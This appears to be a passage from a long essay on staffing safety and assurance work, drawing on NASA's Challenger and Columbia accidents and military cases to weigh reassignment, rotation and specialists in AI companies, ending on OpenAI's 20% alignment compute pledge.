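Reassignment can produce a lot of work quickly. Suppose a company moves 150 engineers to security for three months. They work at half a specialist's speed for the first month while they learn, and at full speed after that. Together they do 375 months of specialist work. If the company instead hired 30 specialists, who all started after a six-month search, they would finish the same amount of work 18 and a half months after the decision to hire.

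The engineers may never become as fast as specialists, at least on difficult tasks. If they work at half speed for the whole three months, they do 225 months' work, and the specialists catch up after 13 and a half months. For some tasks, such as investigating a skilled intruder, adding many inexperienced people might even slow the specialists down, because they would have to answer the newcomers' questions. Reassignment works best when an expert can write instructions that many engineers can follow, each in the part of the system they know. One example is retiring an old service, since the engineers who use it know best what will break.

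Specialists have the advantage after the temporary staff leave, because they can maintain what the push achieved. Suppose a large temporary team cuts the number of accounts with permanent access to model weights from 1,000 to 200. As staff join and start projects, the company grants permanent access to 20 more accounts a week. If nobody removes any, the number returns to 1,000 in 40 weeks. One permanent specialist who could review and remove 20 a week would keep it at 200.

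The problem may be worse just after a push, when product engineers return to three months of postponed features that managers will want quickly. The company may then create new services and accounts faster than before, with fewer people checking them.

Temporary staff take some knowledge back with them. An engineer who has spent weeks removing old accounts is less likely to create another one carelessly, and knows whom to ask when a design looks risky. The security team also learns more about how the products work. These benefits can't be measured in hours of security work, and they might justify moving people even if specialists could have done the job alone. But they fade as people leave, and in a company growing as fast as Anthropic, most engineers will soon have joined after the push.

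A temporary move also avoids a pay problem. A pretraining researcher who earned $600,000 could spend three months on security at the same salary. If Anthropic's advertised ranges also applied to transfers, a permanent move to the security engineer's job would cut the researcher's pay by at least $195,000. Few capability researchers are likely to volunteer for that. The company could let the researcher keep the old salary, but colleagues doing the same work for less might object.

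### Rotation

A company could make such moves routine by rotating staff between capability work and assurance. How well this works depends on how long people stay. Suppose an assurance team has 12 posts and a newcomer needs three months to learn the job. If everyone stays for six months, 24 people pass through the team each year, but the team spends half its time learning. Two-year stays would reduce learning to an eighth of the team's time, but only six people would pass through each year.

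Combining permanent and rotating posts can work better. With nine permanent posts and three that change every six months, six people still pass through each year and the team still spends an eighth of its time learning. But the company also has nine people with years of experience, who can supervise the newcomers and handle the hardest cases. This calculation leaves out turnover among the nine. They may also get so used to the company's methods that they stop noticing weaknesses, which people newly arrived from the product teams can point out.

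Before a temporary push starts, the company can also plan for how it will end. A team's exit criterion might be that no more than 200 accounts have permanent access to model weights. The team could meet this and return to its old work, leaving nobody responsible if the number began to rise again. A better criterion would also require that a named member of the permanent staff has taken over reviewing access and has enough time to do it.

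## What happened at NASA when its safety staff shrank?

NASA had a large permanent safety staff when it was sending astronauts to the Moon. That staff was much smaller by 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the Shuttle's booster rockets, and putty shielded the rings from burning fuel. On *Challenger*, flame from a leaking joint in the right booster burned through the main fuel tank. O-rings had been damaged on earlier flights, so investigators also had to explain why NASA had kept flying.

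The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Space Shuttle Challenger accident for the president, titled one chapter of its 1986 report "The Silent Safety Program". Its members heard many hours of testimony before realising that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff.

### How far did the staff shrink?

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety, reliability and quality across the agency, with a staff of 20. One of them spent 25% of his time on the Shuttle's reliability and quality and another spent 10%, a combined 14 hours in a 40-hour week.

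NASA had about 500 safety and quality professionals in 1986, 71% fewer than in 1970, according to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), which cites the chief engineer's office. That implies about 1,700 in 1970. Most of NASA's safety staff worked at its centres around the country.

The rest of the agency had shrunk too, from about 36,000 people to 22,000, but safety staff shrank faster, from just under 5% of the workforce to 2.3%. A proportional cut would have left about 1,050 of them. This comparison is rough because the 36,000 figure seems to date from the peak years of the Apollo Moon programme. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, puts the workforce at about 35,900 in 1967. If it was already smaller by 1970, the safety share fell further than this.

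The 71% fall covers only NASA's own employees. NASA said it had ended some projects it used to run itself and transferred some safety work to other parts of its centres. Contractors and the Defense Department did many of the inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Cuts in NASA Oversight of Shuttle Program Hit* (1986) reported a week after the accident that NASA had only about 90 quality inspectors left at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where crews prepared Shuttles for launch, while Lockheed, the main contractor there, had more than 400. The total number of people checking the Shuttle may therefore have fallen much less than 71%, but more of them now worked for the companies whose work they checked.

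### Data that nobody put together

The Rogers Commission counted one O-ring problem in the joints between booster segments during the Shuttle's first nine flights. More than half of the next sixteen flights, ending with *Challenger*'s last, had one. Wiley Bunn, the director of reliability and quality at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, told the commission that his staff had the data, and that it "just jumps off the page at you" once someone assembles it properly.

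The table of flights might also have pointed to a cause. NASA had changed several procedures. For example, it had doubled the pressure in its leak tests of the joints, from 100 to 200 pounds per square inch. The commission concluded that the higher pressure had probably caused the damage by blowing holes in the putty, which let hot gas reach the rings. But Jesse Moore, the head of space flight, had heard from the booster project that the higher pressure would reduce the damage.

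One person could have done the missing O-ring trend analysis in a few days, so its absence is weak evidence that NASA needed hundreds more safety staff. It is better evidence that some routine safety work was not getting done. Analysing trends was a normal duty of Marshall's quality department, but nobody there did it for the O-rings. The commission found that the department was losing staff while the number of flights was rising, which may explain the omission.

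Another possible reason is that NASA didn't value this kind of analysis. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) argues that the agency's resistance to calculating failure probabilities contributed to the accident. "Statistics don't count for anything," said Will Willoughby, who had been head of reliability and safety during the Moon landings. He held that post when the safety programme was at its strongest, so the later cuts can't have caused this attitude.

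### Reports that stopped arriving

Until 1983, Marshall had to report problems and trends in flight-critical hardware to the managers of the whole Shuttle programme, at the Johnson Space Center in Texas. NASA then limited the requirement to problems with shared hardware or with the connections between parts. In 1984 and 1985, none of Marshall's monthly problem reports went to the programme managers, and the only copy sent to Johnson went to an engineer in flight control.

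Johnson's own director of safety, reliability and quality had proposed the new rule. He later said he had wanted to streamline the system because the old requirements were not productive once the Shuttle was in regular operation.

Johnson had many safety engineers in a separate department, and NASA later reorganised the safety offices at Marshall and Kennedy along similar lines. But Johnson's engineers lacked expertise in Marshall's hardware and, after 1983, also lacked Marshall's reports, and neither their numbers nor their separate department could make up for this.

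Even the problem reports that did circulate contained a serious mistake. Since 1982 NASA had officially classified the joint between segments as having no backup, meaning its failure could destroy the Shuttle. Most of the reports still listed a second seal that would hold if the first failed. The error was still in the system five weeks after the accident.

### Who could object?

Bunn reported to Marshall's director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of Shuttle hardware. At Kennedy, most safety groups reported to the supervisors responsible for preparing the Shuttle. The Rogers Commission concluded that these arrangements had weakened the safety staff's role as a watchdog. This conclusion is plausible, but the Commission's chapter on safety describes no case in which Bunn's superior overruled him about the O-rings.

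The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued in a teleconference with Marshall that the weather was too cold. Nobody thought to invite safety or quality staff. The team that made the main decisions during the countdown had no safety representative either.

The House committee put more emphasis on a meeting five months earlier. On 19 August 1985, Thiokol gave officials at NASA headquarters a detailed history of the O-ring damage. Henry Quong, the director of reliability and quality in the chief engineer's office, attended. He did not answer to the managers who ran the Shuttle, so he had some of the independence that Bunn lacked. Yet neither he nor anyone else there recommended grounding the fleet. Thiokol itself concluded that flying was safe as long as the joints passed the leak test at 200 pounds per square inch, the pressure that was probably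 making the holes.

The committee blamed several years of poor technical decisions by senior people at NASA and Thiokol, rather than poor communication. It found no evidence that middle managers had hidden information they thought was important. But it found that the safety programme lacked the people, facilities and expertise to review the design engineers' decision to accept the damage. Quong may therefore have stayed silent because he judged the risk badly, or because he had nobody who could check Thiokol's analysis for him.

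### Pressure to launch

NASA wanted to reach 24 flights a year. It flew five Shuttle missions in 1984 and nine in 1985, and planned 15 for 1986. More flights meant more problems to investigate and less time to do it before the next launch. When *Challenger* took off, staff had not yet entered the previous flight's O-ring damage into the problem-tracking system, and the *Challenger* crew did not know about a serious brake failure on that earlier flight.

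The committee also criticised the contracts. Thiokol's fee, probably about $75 million, depended mainly on keeping costs down. It would lose $10 million if its booster caused the worst kind of failure, but nothing if the O-rings were damaged and the Shuttle returned safely. As in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the contract rewarded results that were easy to measure. One Thiokol engineer had proposed a short-term repair that he thought would delay deliveries by a month or two. The committee did not think anyone would knowingly have risked a crew to earn the fee, but it thought different terms would have given Thiokol a stronger reason to repair a fault that its managers wrongly believed was tolerable.

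More safety staff would have helped with some of these problems more than others.

| Problem before the launch | What more safety staff could have done | What else NASA needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody noticed the trend in O-ring damage | Draw up the table of flights and look for a cause | Managers who accepted statistical evidence |
| Marshall's reports did not reach programme managers | Very little | The reporting rule it had dropped in 1983 |
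| Reports listed a backup seal that NASA could not count on | Check the entries against the official classification | A way to alert everyone who had read the error |
| Officials agreed in August 1985 to keep flying | Repeat Thiokol's analysis independently | Safety staff who understood rocket seals |
| Nobody from safety joined the teleconference | Very little | A rule that safety staff must take part |

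### The reforms after 1986

The commission recommended a safety office that reported directly to the head of NASA, with authority throughout the agency. By 1987 NASA had created the office and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it. Each centre's safety director now reported to the head of that centre. At Marshall and Kennedy, NASA moved quality staff out of the engineering departments. It also set up a division to analyse trends, began building a shared database of problems, and introduced a way for employees and contractors to take a concern to an independent agent if the usual channels failed.

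NASA expected its safety workforce to grow by about 24% in 1987 and 35% in 1988. If the second increase came on top of the first, the workforce would grow from 500 people to about 840, still less than half the number in 1970. Meanwhile, contractors were losing experienced people because no Shuttles were flying. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reports that NASA announced more than 1,100 layoffs at Kennedy contractors in September 1986. The layoffs affected technicians and quality-control staff, but not engineers. NASA hoped to rehire many of the laid-off workers a year later.

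NASA's new safety office warned in *Lessons Learned From Challenger* (1988) that people forget lessons as management systems and key staff change.

In 1979, a contractor identified 38 ways in which the Shuttle's software could behave dangerously. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (National Research Council, 1993) found that by the early 1990s, the software's developers seemed not to know that this analysis existed. The only person involved who knew about it was a member of the headquarters safety office who had worked on it in an earlier job.

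Johnson now had nearly 400 people in safety, reliability and quality, but only 16 of them, or 4%, covered flight software. The headquarters office could comment and audit, but it couldn't make the centres follow its advice. After four years, not everyone had agreed to a draft standard for software safety. The council acknowledged that NASA had corrected many of the faults found after *Challenger*. But NASA was again assuming, this time with software, that it could relax safety procedures once a system was in regular use.

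### The cuts of the 1990s

NASA's workforce then shrank again. Government Executive's *The Few, the Tired* (2001) reports that the number of civil servants fell from 24,900 in 1993 to just over 18,000 in 1999, and that the contractor workforce at NASA's sites fell by about 17%. These figures cover all kinds of work, so they don't show how many safety staff NASA lost.

NASA's head, Daniel Goldin, argued that a large workforce couldn't guarantee safety. In *NASA Staff Cuts Stir Fears for Shuttle Safety* (Los Angeles Times, March 1996), he cited redesigned engine pumps that engineers no longer had to take apart routinely for inspection. "This is how you get safety," he said. "You don't get it from adding inspectors." He had a good case for the pumps, because a more reliable part needs less checking, but the same argument doesn't justify cutting inspections of parts that nobody has improved.

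Several senior managers disagreed with the wider cuts. Jeremiah Pearson, who had run human space flight, said he had left because NASA was cutting the Shuttle workforce too quickly. Bryan O'Connor, a former Shuttle director, objected to moving control of the programme from Washington to Johnson, because the commission had wanted it there to reduce rivalry between the centres. Goldin consulted other senior managers, found that none agreed with O'Connor, and went ahead with the move.

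At first, the evidence seemed to support Goldin. GAO (1995) found that NASA had cut contract labour for Shuttle operations from 19,556 full-time equivalents to 15,902 in two years. Four studies had found no harm to safety, and one of them reported that 18 indirect measures of the Shuttle's performance had stayed the same or improved. A management review said that NASA could reduce safety oversight further because the programme had matured. But GAO pointed out that nobody could measure the Shuttle's safety directly, so NASA couldn't easily tell how much more it could cut.

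Safe flights also couldn't show whether the cuts had raised the risk. A consulting firm estimated that the risk of losing a Shuttle had fallen from 1 in 76 per flight after *Challenger* to 1 in 146 by 1995. The chance of completing 50 flights without a disaster is 71% at a risk of 1 in 146, and still 52% at 1 in 76. NASA was launching at most eight Shuttles a year, so even six years of safe flights would have told it little about whether the cuts had undone the improvement.

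### Columbia and the Navy's reactors

On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle *Columbia* broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing.

NASA had seen foam come off the tank before. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *History As Cause* (2003) says that foam may have come off on every flight, and that the same part of the tank lost foam on 10% of the flights for which visible evidence existed. The board compared this history with the O-rings' and called both a "normalization of deviance". In both cases, damage that the design did not allow for came to seem acceptable because Shuttles had survived it on earlier flights.

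The board blamed NASA's leaders for part of this, but said the White House and Congress also had to take responsibility for their decisions. The Shuttle programme had lost 40% of its purchasing power in a decade while trying to keep to its launch schedule. A safety department could warn about the effects of such a budget but had no power to change it.

*A Silent Safety Program* (Goodin, 2006), a paper by a NASA employee, quotes the board's description of the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, which the board contrasted with NASA. The Navy programme encourages people to report bad news and voice minority opinions. If nobody disagrees with a proposal, managers have to examine it critically themselves. At NASA, people told the board that it was difficult to get dissenting views to senior management. The board also concluded that the checks and balances the safety system should have provided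 were not working.

Under the Navy's rule, NASA's managers would have treated the unanimous advice in August 1985 to keep flying as a reason to look for objections. They might have asked someone to argue for grounding the fleet, or to test whether the leak check was doing damage. This would have required a few people with the right expertise, not a return to 1970 staffing levels.

The comparison doesn't prove that encouraging dissent keeps the Navy's reactors safe. The Navy has run many reactors for decades and can learn from small faults in all of them, while NASA had only a few Shuttles. The board also chose an organisation with a good reputation after an accident at one with a bad record. A fairer test would include organisations that encourage dissent and still have accidents.

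### How much can two accidents prove?

The *Challenger* accident shows that an organisation can have the data it needs to recognise a danger and still not recognise it. It also shows that contractors' inspectors do not necessarily catch what an agency's own staff miss. The House committee found that a quality representative at Thiokol had recorded temperature tests of the O-rings as complete when nobody had carried them out.

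Two accidents can't show how much a given cut in safety staff raises the risk of another. Before *Challenger*, NASA had fewer safety staff, weaker reporting rules and a faster launch schedule at the same time. After it, the agency changed staffing, reporting lines and hardware together. No similar space agency kept its safety staff while making the other changes, so there is no case to compare with NASA's.

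Accidents also affect staffing. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a fire during a test of an Apollo spacecraft. According to the National Research Council, the fire spurred NASA to build one of the best safety programmes of its time. The agency let that programme weaken during years of success, then expanded it again after the loss of *Challenger*. Someone comparing staff numbers with accidents might therefore find many safety staff just after a disaster and wrongly conclude that they had done no good.

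The reforms after *Challenger*, as NASA maintained them, were not enough to prevent the *Columbia* accident. The accident doesn't establish whether they would have been enough if NASA had kept the larger workforce, given the headquarters safety office real authority or launched fewer Shuttles.

Flights that landed safely could provide better evidence than the two that did not. An investigator could list every known fault on those flights and find out, for each one, how many safety staff covered the hardware, whether they noticed the fault, whom they told and how long NASA took to repair it. If NASA found faults sooner in parts with more safety staff, under the same reporting rules and launch schedule, that would be good evidence that staff numbers mattered.

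## What happened in armed forces that favoured some specialities over others?

Armed forces promote almost entirely from within, so the specialities they reward today supply their commanders 20 years later. Specialist narrowing happens when hiring, training and promotion concentrate on a few specialities, so that the others lose people, skill and standing. It may help explain why Japan failed to protect its merchant ships in the Second World War, and how the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads in 2007. Two fatal collisions involving American destroyers in 2017 suggest that it is also dangerous to give officers many jobs when they have been thoroughly trained in few of them.

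### Japan's unprotected merchant ships

Japan imported 90% of its oil and most of its iron and rubber. It began the Pacific War in December 1941 with about 6.4 million tons of merchant shipping and ended it with less than 1.5 million, mainly because of American submarines.

The standard defence was the convoy, in which merchant ships sail in a group guarded by warships. The Japanese navy had prepared instead for a single decisive battle with the American fleet. According to *Operating Below Crush Depth*, a military student's thesis (Grogan, 2011), even the navy's submarines were meant for that battle, and they accomplished little despite advanced designs and well-trained crews.

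During World War II, the Japanese navy's staffing favoured fleet operations over protecting shipping. Motin, in *Japan’s Puzzling Failure in Anti-Submarine Warfare During World War II*, writes that about ten officers on the naval staff worked on fleet operations while one, and later two, worked on protecting shipping. He gives no source for those numbers. He also reports that the navy kept assigning graduates of civilian marine schools to escort duty instead of officers from its own academy, and that it granted 40 of the 360 escort frigates requested.

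Captain Atsushi Oi, who served on the staff of Japan's escort command, told American interrogators about its history two months after the surrender. The transcript, WW2DB's *Interrogation Nav 11, Captain Atsushi Oi* (1945), dates the command's creation to November 1943, almost two years into the war. In August 1944 the navy put it under the Combined Fleet, the main battle force, which could then take escort ships and patrol aircraft for its own operations. Oi said he had fewer escorts after the change, and that American carrier attacks in October practically wiped out the aircraft suited to hunting submarines. Few escorts had radar before September 1944, because most of it went to the fighting ships. Oi had reason to blame other commands, but in USSBS's *Interrogation Nav No. 45* (1945), an officer who had commanded an escort vessel also spoke of a shortage of escorts.

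American investigators found that the Japanese navy's high command had considered nearly every advanced form of anti-submarine warfare, and that the navy's researchers had worked on sonar, radar and better depth charges. *Japanese Anti-Submarine Warfare and Weapons* describes an enormous gap between these ideas and what the navy achieved with them. The navy therefore lacked ships, equipment and trained crews more than it lacked ideas.

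Planners had also forecast how much shipping Japan would lose, using First World War figures that were low because the Allies had learned to protect their ships. The table compares the forecast with the losses given in *Death from Below, Salvation from Above*, an essay by Ramirez, a US Navy officer.

| Year of the war | Forecast loss (tons) | Actual loss (tons) |
|---|---|---|
| First (1942) | 800,000–1,100,000 | 977,927 |
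| Second (1943) | 700,000–800,000 | 1,767,642 |
| Third (1944) | 700,000–800,000 | 3,823,485 |

In 1942 the losses were within the forecast, so the navy had little sign that its plan was failing. The error became obvious only in 1943, and the navy set up the escort command at the end of that year. Bad information about the enemy made matters worse. Oi said the navy estimated that it was sinking 16 American submarines a month, but the United States lost only 52 in the whole war.

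### Did ambitious officers avoid escort work?

The career explanation is that officers saw no future in guarding merchant ships, so the best of them chose other specialities and nobody with influence argued for the work. A theory by the political scientist Stephen Rosen supports this explanation. He argues that military innovations succeed when senior officers create a career path for junior officers with the new skills.

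Tsukamoto (2016), in *Japan's "Carrier Revolution" in the Interwar Period*, tests Rosen's theory on Japanese naval aviation, and his findings on promotion complicate the story for escorts. An officer's class rank at the Naval Academy largely determined his career. Job performance might matter slightly until he became a lieutenant, but after that promotion followed class rank almost exactly. The navy also expected every healthy and reasonably competent graduate to reach captain. It spread its best graduates evenly among specialities such as gunnery, torpedoes and aviation, sometimes against their wishes. An ambitious officer therefore had less to gain from choosing a glamorous speciality than he would have had in a navy where speciality decided promotion.

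Giving each speciality an equal share of good graduates helped only the work that the Japanese navy recognised as a speciality. Aviation had its own department and training course, so it received its share even though it was not the navy's top priority. A task without an established branch would have received none. Careers may therefore have influenced staffing in Japan more through which specialities existed than through individual officers' choices.

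The promise of a captaincy also kept the number of officers down. In December 1941 the navy had 492 captains. If, for illustration, each spent five years in that rank, about 98 posts would open each year, and academy classes much larger than that would eventually produce more captains than posts. Classes rarely exceeded 200 before 1933, and only 62 men graduated in 1925. The navy also estimated its personnel costs only after the government approved money for ships and aircraft, although its officers believed that training a commander took 20 years.

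Given this shortage, the navy may have had too few academy graduates for every ship, and might have put civilian-school graduates on escorts even if it had thought highly of escort work. But it still chose to assign its academy graduates to the fleet rather than to the escorts.

Britain's Royal Navy also had a ranking of specialities. *Specialization and Promotion*, an article by one of its officers, follows the men who became lieutenants in 1931. Of the 163 still pursuing a naval career in 1939, 99 had specialised, 14 of them in gunnery and ten in anti-submarine work. The officer says gunnery offered the best chance of promotion, but he remembers anti-submarine work as an up-and-coming branch in the early 1930s, with good prospects for those who joined first. Evidently, other specialities can still attract officers when one has the most prestige, provided that they exist as careers.

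### Generals, shipyards and a short war

Ramirez blames weak civilian control. Britain's navy had the same preference for battle in the First World War, and at first it also resisted convoys. In April 1917 German submarines sank 834,599 tons of shipping. The Admiralty, which ran the navy, believed it would have to protect 5,000 arrivals and departures a week, a number that included coastal traffic and ships crossing the English Channel. Reginald Henderson, a naval officer, obtained figures from the Ministry of Shipping showing that only 120 to 140 ocean-going ships arrived each week and as many left, about a twentieth of the total.

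On 25 April the prime minister, David Lloyd George, announced that he would visit the Admiralty. The next day the head of its anti-submarine division, who had opposed convoys until then, recommended them. By November monthly losses had fallen to 259,251 tons.

The historian Arthur Marder, on whom Ramirez relies for much of this, did not think the visit had changed the Admiralty's mind. If the corrected figures changed it, then Japan lacked an outside body with its own numbers, as Britain had, as much as it lacked a prime minister with authority. Japan's army and navy withheld information on warships and fuel from the civilian cabinet, so even a bolder cabinet would have had trouble finding their mistakes. Japan's navy also had less excuse for making them, because it had escorted Allied convoys in the First World War, some of them in the Mediterranean.

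The army and navy also distrusted each other. Each ran its own shipping office, and empty ships going to collect cargo sometimes met other empty ships sailing the opposite way. When the interrogators asked Oi who had been responsible for routing merchant ships to the south, he said he thought "no definite person" had been, which left a coverage gap in one of the most important tasks of the war. The historian Friedman notes that Rear Admiral Tanaka Raizo, who had led a destroyer squadron, listed rivalry with the army among the causes of defeat, along with a divided naval command and the failure to develop radar.

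Motin thinks the rivalry wasted ships and also led the navy to favour offensive operations, because these justified larger budgets and kept the government from giving resources to the army. That would explain why the navy chose distant conquests that were hard to supply. It explains less well why the navy gave so few of the resources it won to the escorts those conquests needed.

Scarcity limited what Japan could do in any case. Its shipyards produced about 400,000 tons of warships a year just before the war and less than half that tonnage of merchant ships. The Diplomat points out that Britain's larger merchant fleet gave it room to make mistakes and learn from them, which Japan didn't have. A shortage of steel and shipyards could explain the missing frigates, but it hardly explains why only two staff officers worked on the problem, since adding a third would have taken almost no resources.

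The same article in The Diplomat suggests that Japan's leaders might have chosen not to prepare because they believed they could win only a short war, so protecting trade for years would have been pointless. According to the Naval Submarine League, some officers also expected American submarines to leave merchant ships alone, as Japan's own submarines were meant to do.

Both beliefs should have made the Japanese navy more careful to protect its warships. If one battle would decide the war, the navy needed its carriers for that battle, and if enemy submarines spared merchant ships, they would hunt carriers instead. Yet submarines sank eight Japanese carriers and a battleship. A deliberate bet on a short war doesn't explain those losses, but poor equipment and a lack of anti-submarine skill would. The navy had neglected anti-submarine work, but the warships it favoured depended on that work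 too.

### The Air Force's nuclear mission

During the Cold War, the US Air Force's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles belonged to Strategic Air Command, one of the most powerful organisations in the service. The Air Force abolished it in 1992, after the collapse of the Soviet Union, and moved the bombers and missiles to separate commands that also had other work. Bomber crews spent more of their time on conventional bombing, which the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required, and nuclear experience became less useful for promotion to the highest ranks.

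On 29 August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded 12 cruise missiles onto a B-52 bomber. Six of the missiles carried nuclear warheads, though none should have. Several people responsible for checking the missiles failed to do so properly. The bomber stood overnight without the guard that nuclear weapons require, then flew to Louisiana the next day. It stood there for hours more before anyone noticed the warheads, about 36 hours after they had left their storage site.

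In 2008 the Pentagon learned that the Air Force had mistakenly sent parts of nuclear missiles to Taiwan. The defense secretary, Robert Gates, removed the Air Force's civilian and military heads and asked a predecessor, James Schlesinger, to lead a task force. In its report on the Air Force that September, the task force found that the service's commitment to the nuclear mission and its nuclear expertise had severely declined. It recommended putting the bombers and missiles under one command.

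Lost expertise probably does not explain the Minot error itself. The crews had routine procedures for telling a real warhead from a dummy, but they had stopped following them carefully. A decline in the speciality's standing could have caused this if supervisors no longer inspected the work closely or expected anyone above them to ask about it. But people also take shortcuts in respected jobs, particularly after repeating a task for years without an accident. The task force began after two embarrassing failures, and it may have found decline partly because it was looking for it.

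It made sense to move some people and promotions from nuclear to conventional work, because the United States had far fewer nuclear weapons than during the Cold War and had fought several wars without using them. But the minimum number of careful people needed to guard a stockpile does not shrink in proportion to the number of weapons.

The Air Force afterwards tried to make nuclear work a better career. In 2009 it created Global Strike Command to run the bombers and the missiles, which gave nuclear specialists a headquarters of their own. It also separated missile officers' careers from those of space officers. Previously, many young officers had left for space work after one tour in an underground missile post, taking their experience with them.

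These changes had not fixed the missile force by 2014, when the Air Force discovered cheating on proficiency tests at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. The investigation implicated nearly 100 missile officers. The pass mark was 90%, but many officers believed they needed perfect scores because commanders used the results to decide whom to promote. The teachers in Holmstrom and Milgrom's example had a similar reason to concentrate on what the tests measured. A separate career path can therefore restore a speciality's standing and still reward the wrong things. After discovering the cheating, the Air Force made the tests pass-or-fail, offered extra pay for nuclear posts and raised the rank of the general who led Global Strike Command.

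### Generalists on American warships

Officers who run the US Navy's surface ships move between types of ship and between jobs in engineering, weapons and navigation, and the successful ones eventually command a ship. Several other navies train separate specialists for engineering and for work on the bridge.

Until 2003, new surface officers in the US Navy spent months in a classroom in Newport, Rhode Island, before joining their first ship. To save money and get them to sea sooner, the Navy replaced the course with computer discs for them to study on board, with help from whichever senior officers had time. In 2012 it brought back classroom training, in a shorter course of about eight weeks.

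In June 2017 the destroyer USS *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. In August the USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. The Navy investigated both collisions, concluded that they were avoidable, and found poor seamanship on both ships.

The *McCain*'s crew became confused while transferring control of steering and engines between touch-screen consoles and believed they had lost steering. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, found that the crew had too little training on the system. Some of the sailors on watch had come temporarily from a cruiser with different controls, and although they were generally qualified for their posts, they had not been trained on the *McCain*'s equipment.

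The dates make the 2003 decision a weak explanation. A destroyer's captain usually has well over 15 years' service, so the captains of 2017 had joined before the Navy closed the course. Most of the youngest officers on the bridge had joined after the shorter course began. Officers who had missed classroom training altogether were mostly in the middle ranks, where they could still do harm because they taught the newcomers.

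Other causes were at least as direct. Ships based in Japan had a heavy schedule and no fixed periods for training. GAO found that by June 2017, 37% of the warfare certifications of cruiser and destroyer crews there had expired. It had also warned for years about long hours and small crews, and a better course in Newport would not have made sailors less tired. But cutting the course and letting certifications lapse both saved time immediately and did damage that took years to appear.

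In 2021, GAO compared surface officers' careers with those in other parts of the US Navy and in foreign navies. It found that surface officers left the service earlier than officers in comparable American specialities. Most surface officers it surveyed thought specialised careers would prepare them better than the generalist path. These findings are evidence of dissatisfaction, and perhaps of inadequate training, but they do not show that specialists have fewer collisions. A navy of specialists would also need a way to train captains who understand the whole ship.

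The surface navy expected its officers to learn many jobs but cut their training time. A service worried about narrow specialists could make the same mistake by rotating people through neglected jobs too quickly.

### Does promotion come first?

Specialist narrowing could sustain itself in three steps. Promotion boards favour certain specialities, talented juniors choose them, and the seniors who result give them more money and attention. If boards promote people in a neglected speciality at r times the rate of everyone else, and the speciality makes up a share s of junior officers, its share of senior officers will be

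rs / (rs + 1 − s).

Suppose the speciality has 20% of the juniors and r is one half. It will then have 11% of the seniors. If each new generation of juniors copies the balance among the seniors, the speciality's share of senior posts will fall to 6%, and a generation later to 3%, without anyone deciding to abolish it.

Promotion changes a service slowly. Rosen estimates that changing a generation of American naval officers takes about 25 years. Only 15 years passed between the end of Strategic Air Command and the Minot incident, and 14 between the end of the Newport course and the collisions, so promotion alone could not have replaced the senior ranks of either service. Reorganisation, new wars and a training cut can all act within a few years, and they probably had more effect.

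The Japanese navy had enough time for the full sequence of promotion, talent and attention to develop, because its faith in the decisive battle went back to its victories over China and Russia between 1894 and 1905. But of the three cases, Japan is where promotion depended least on an officer's choice of speciality. The full sequence therefore fits none of the three neatly.

The order may even have been reversed in the Air Force, where attention shifted first, when the Soviet Union collapsed and conventional wars began, and promotions followed. The order matters for the remedy. Better careers will attract people to a neglected speciality, but senior leaders who think its mission is unimportant can take them away again.

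### Services that avoided disaster

All three cases are well known because they ended badly, which makes them poor evidence of how dangerous it is to favour a few specialities. Suppose 30 of 40 armed services did so, and three of those 30 suffered a disaster, as did one of the other ten. The risk would be 10% in both groups, but someone who studied only the four disasters would find that three happened in services that favoured a few specialities, and might think this was the cause.

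Countries on the winning side also neglected convoys. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Escort Convoy Still Only Way* argues that the United States and its allies twice suffered terrible losses because they adopted convoys late. The Institute's *Capros Not Convoy Counterattack and Destroy* (1956) disputes the belief that navies should seek out submarines instead of waiting for them near the convoy, and tries to prove with statistics that convoys work far better than any alternative. A preference for attack was therefore common among navies. Japan differed mainly in that it was slower to overcome this preference and had less shipping to spare in the meantime.

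Naval aviation between the world wars allows a better test, because three navies faced the same new technology but handled careers differently. William Moffett, who led American naval aviation, persuaded a presidential board to reserve command of aircraft carriers for aviation officers. The share of American naval officers in aviation rose from 2% in 1916 to 11% in 1928. Since no aviator was yet senior enough for some of the posts, the Navy gave selected senior officers a flying course. One of them, the former battleship captain Joseph Reeves, later shaped how American carriers fought.

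In Britain, the navy shared control of naval aviation with the air force until 1939, and naval officers saw poor prospects for promotion in it. The navy planned to train 144 officers a year as pilots by 1941, up from 24 in 1934, but could not find enough volunteers. In Tsukamoto's account, the contrast supports the first link in the sequence, that better promotion prospects attract talent. The comparison is imperfect, because divided control could also have put volunteers off for other reasons.

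Japan took a third course by assigning good graduates to aviation whether or not they volunteered. Its navy had fewer aviators in senior commands than the Americans did. The admiral who led the carriers to Pearl Harbor was not an aviator and relied heavily on a more junior officer who was, Minoru Genda. The attack still succeeded, so a speciality can perform very well for a time without much power at the top. The navy ran into trouble later, when it lost pilots faster than expected and had too few experienced ones to train replacements.

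## Can a company be held to a promise about assurance staffing?

Nobody outside an AI company can order its staff into assurance work, so regulators, customers and the public have to rely on the company's promises and need some way to tell whether it has kept them. The best-known promise of this kind, which OpenAI made in July 2023, concerned computing power rather than staff. Its wording was loose enough that people can still disagree about what would fulfil it.

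### The 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning AI much smarter than people. Many people remember a broader promise to use 20% of OpenAI's computing power for safety research, as Olson's column in Mint describes it.

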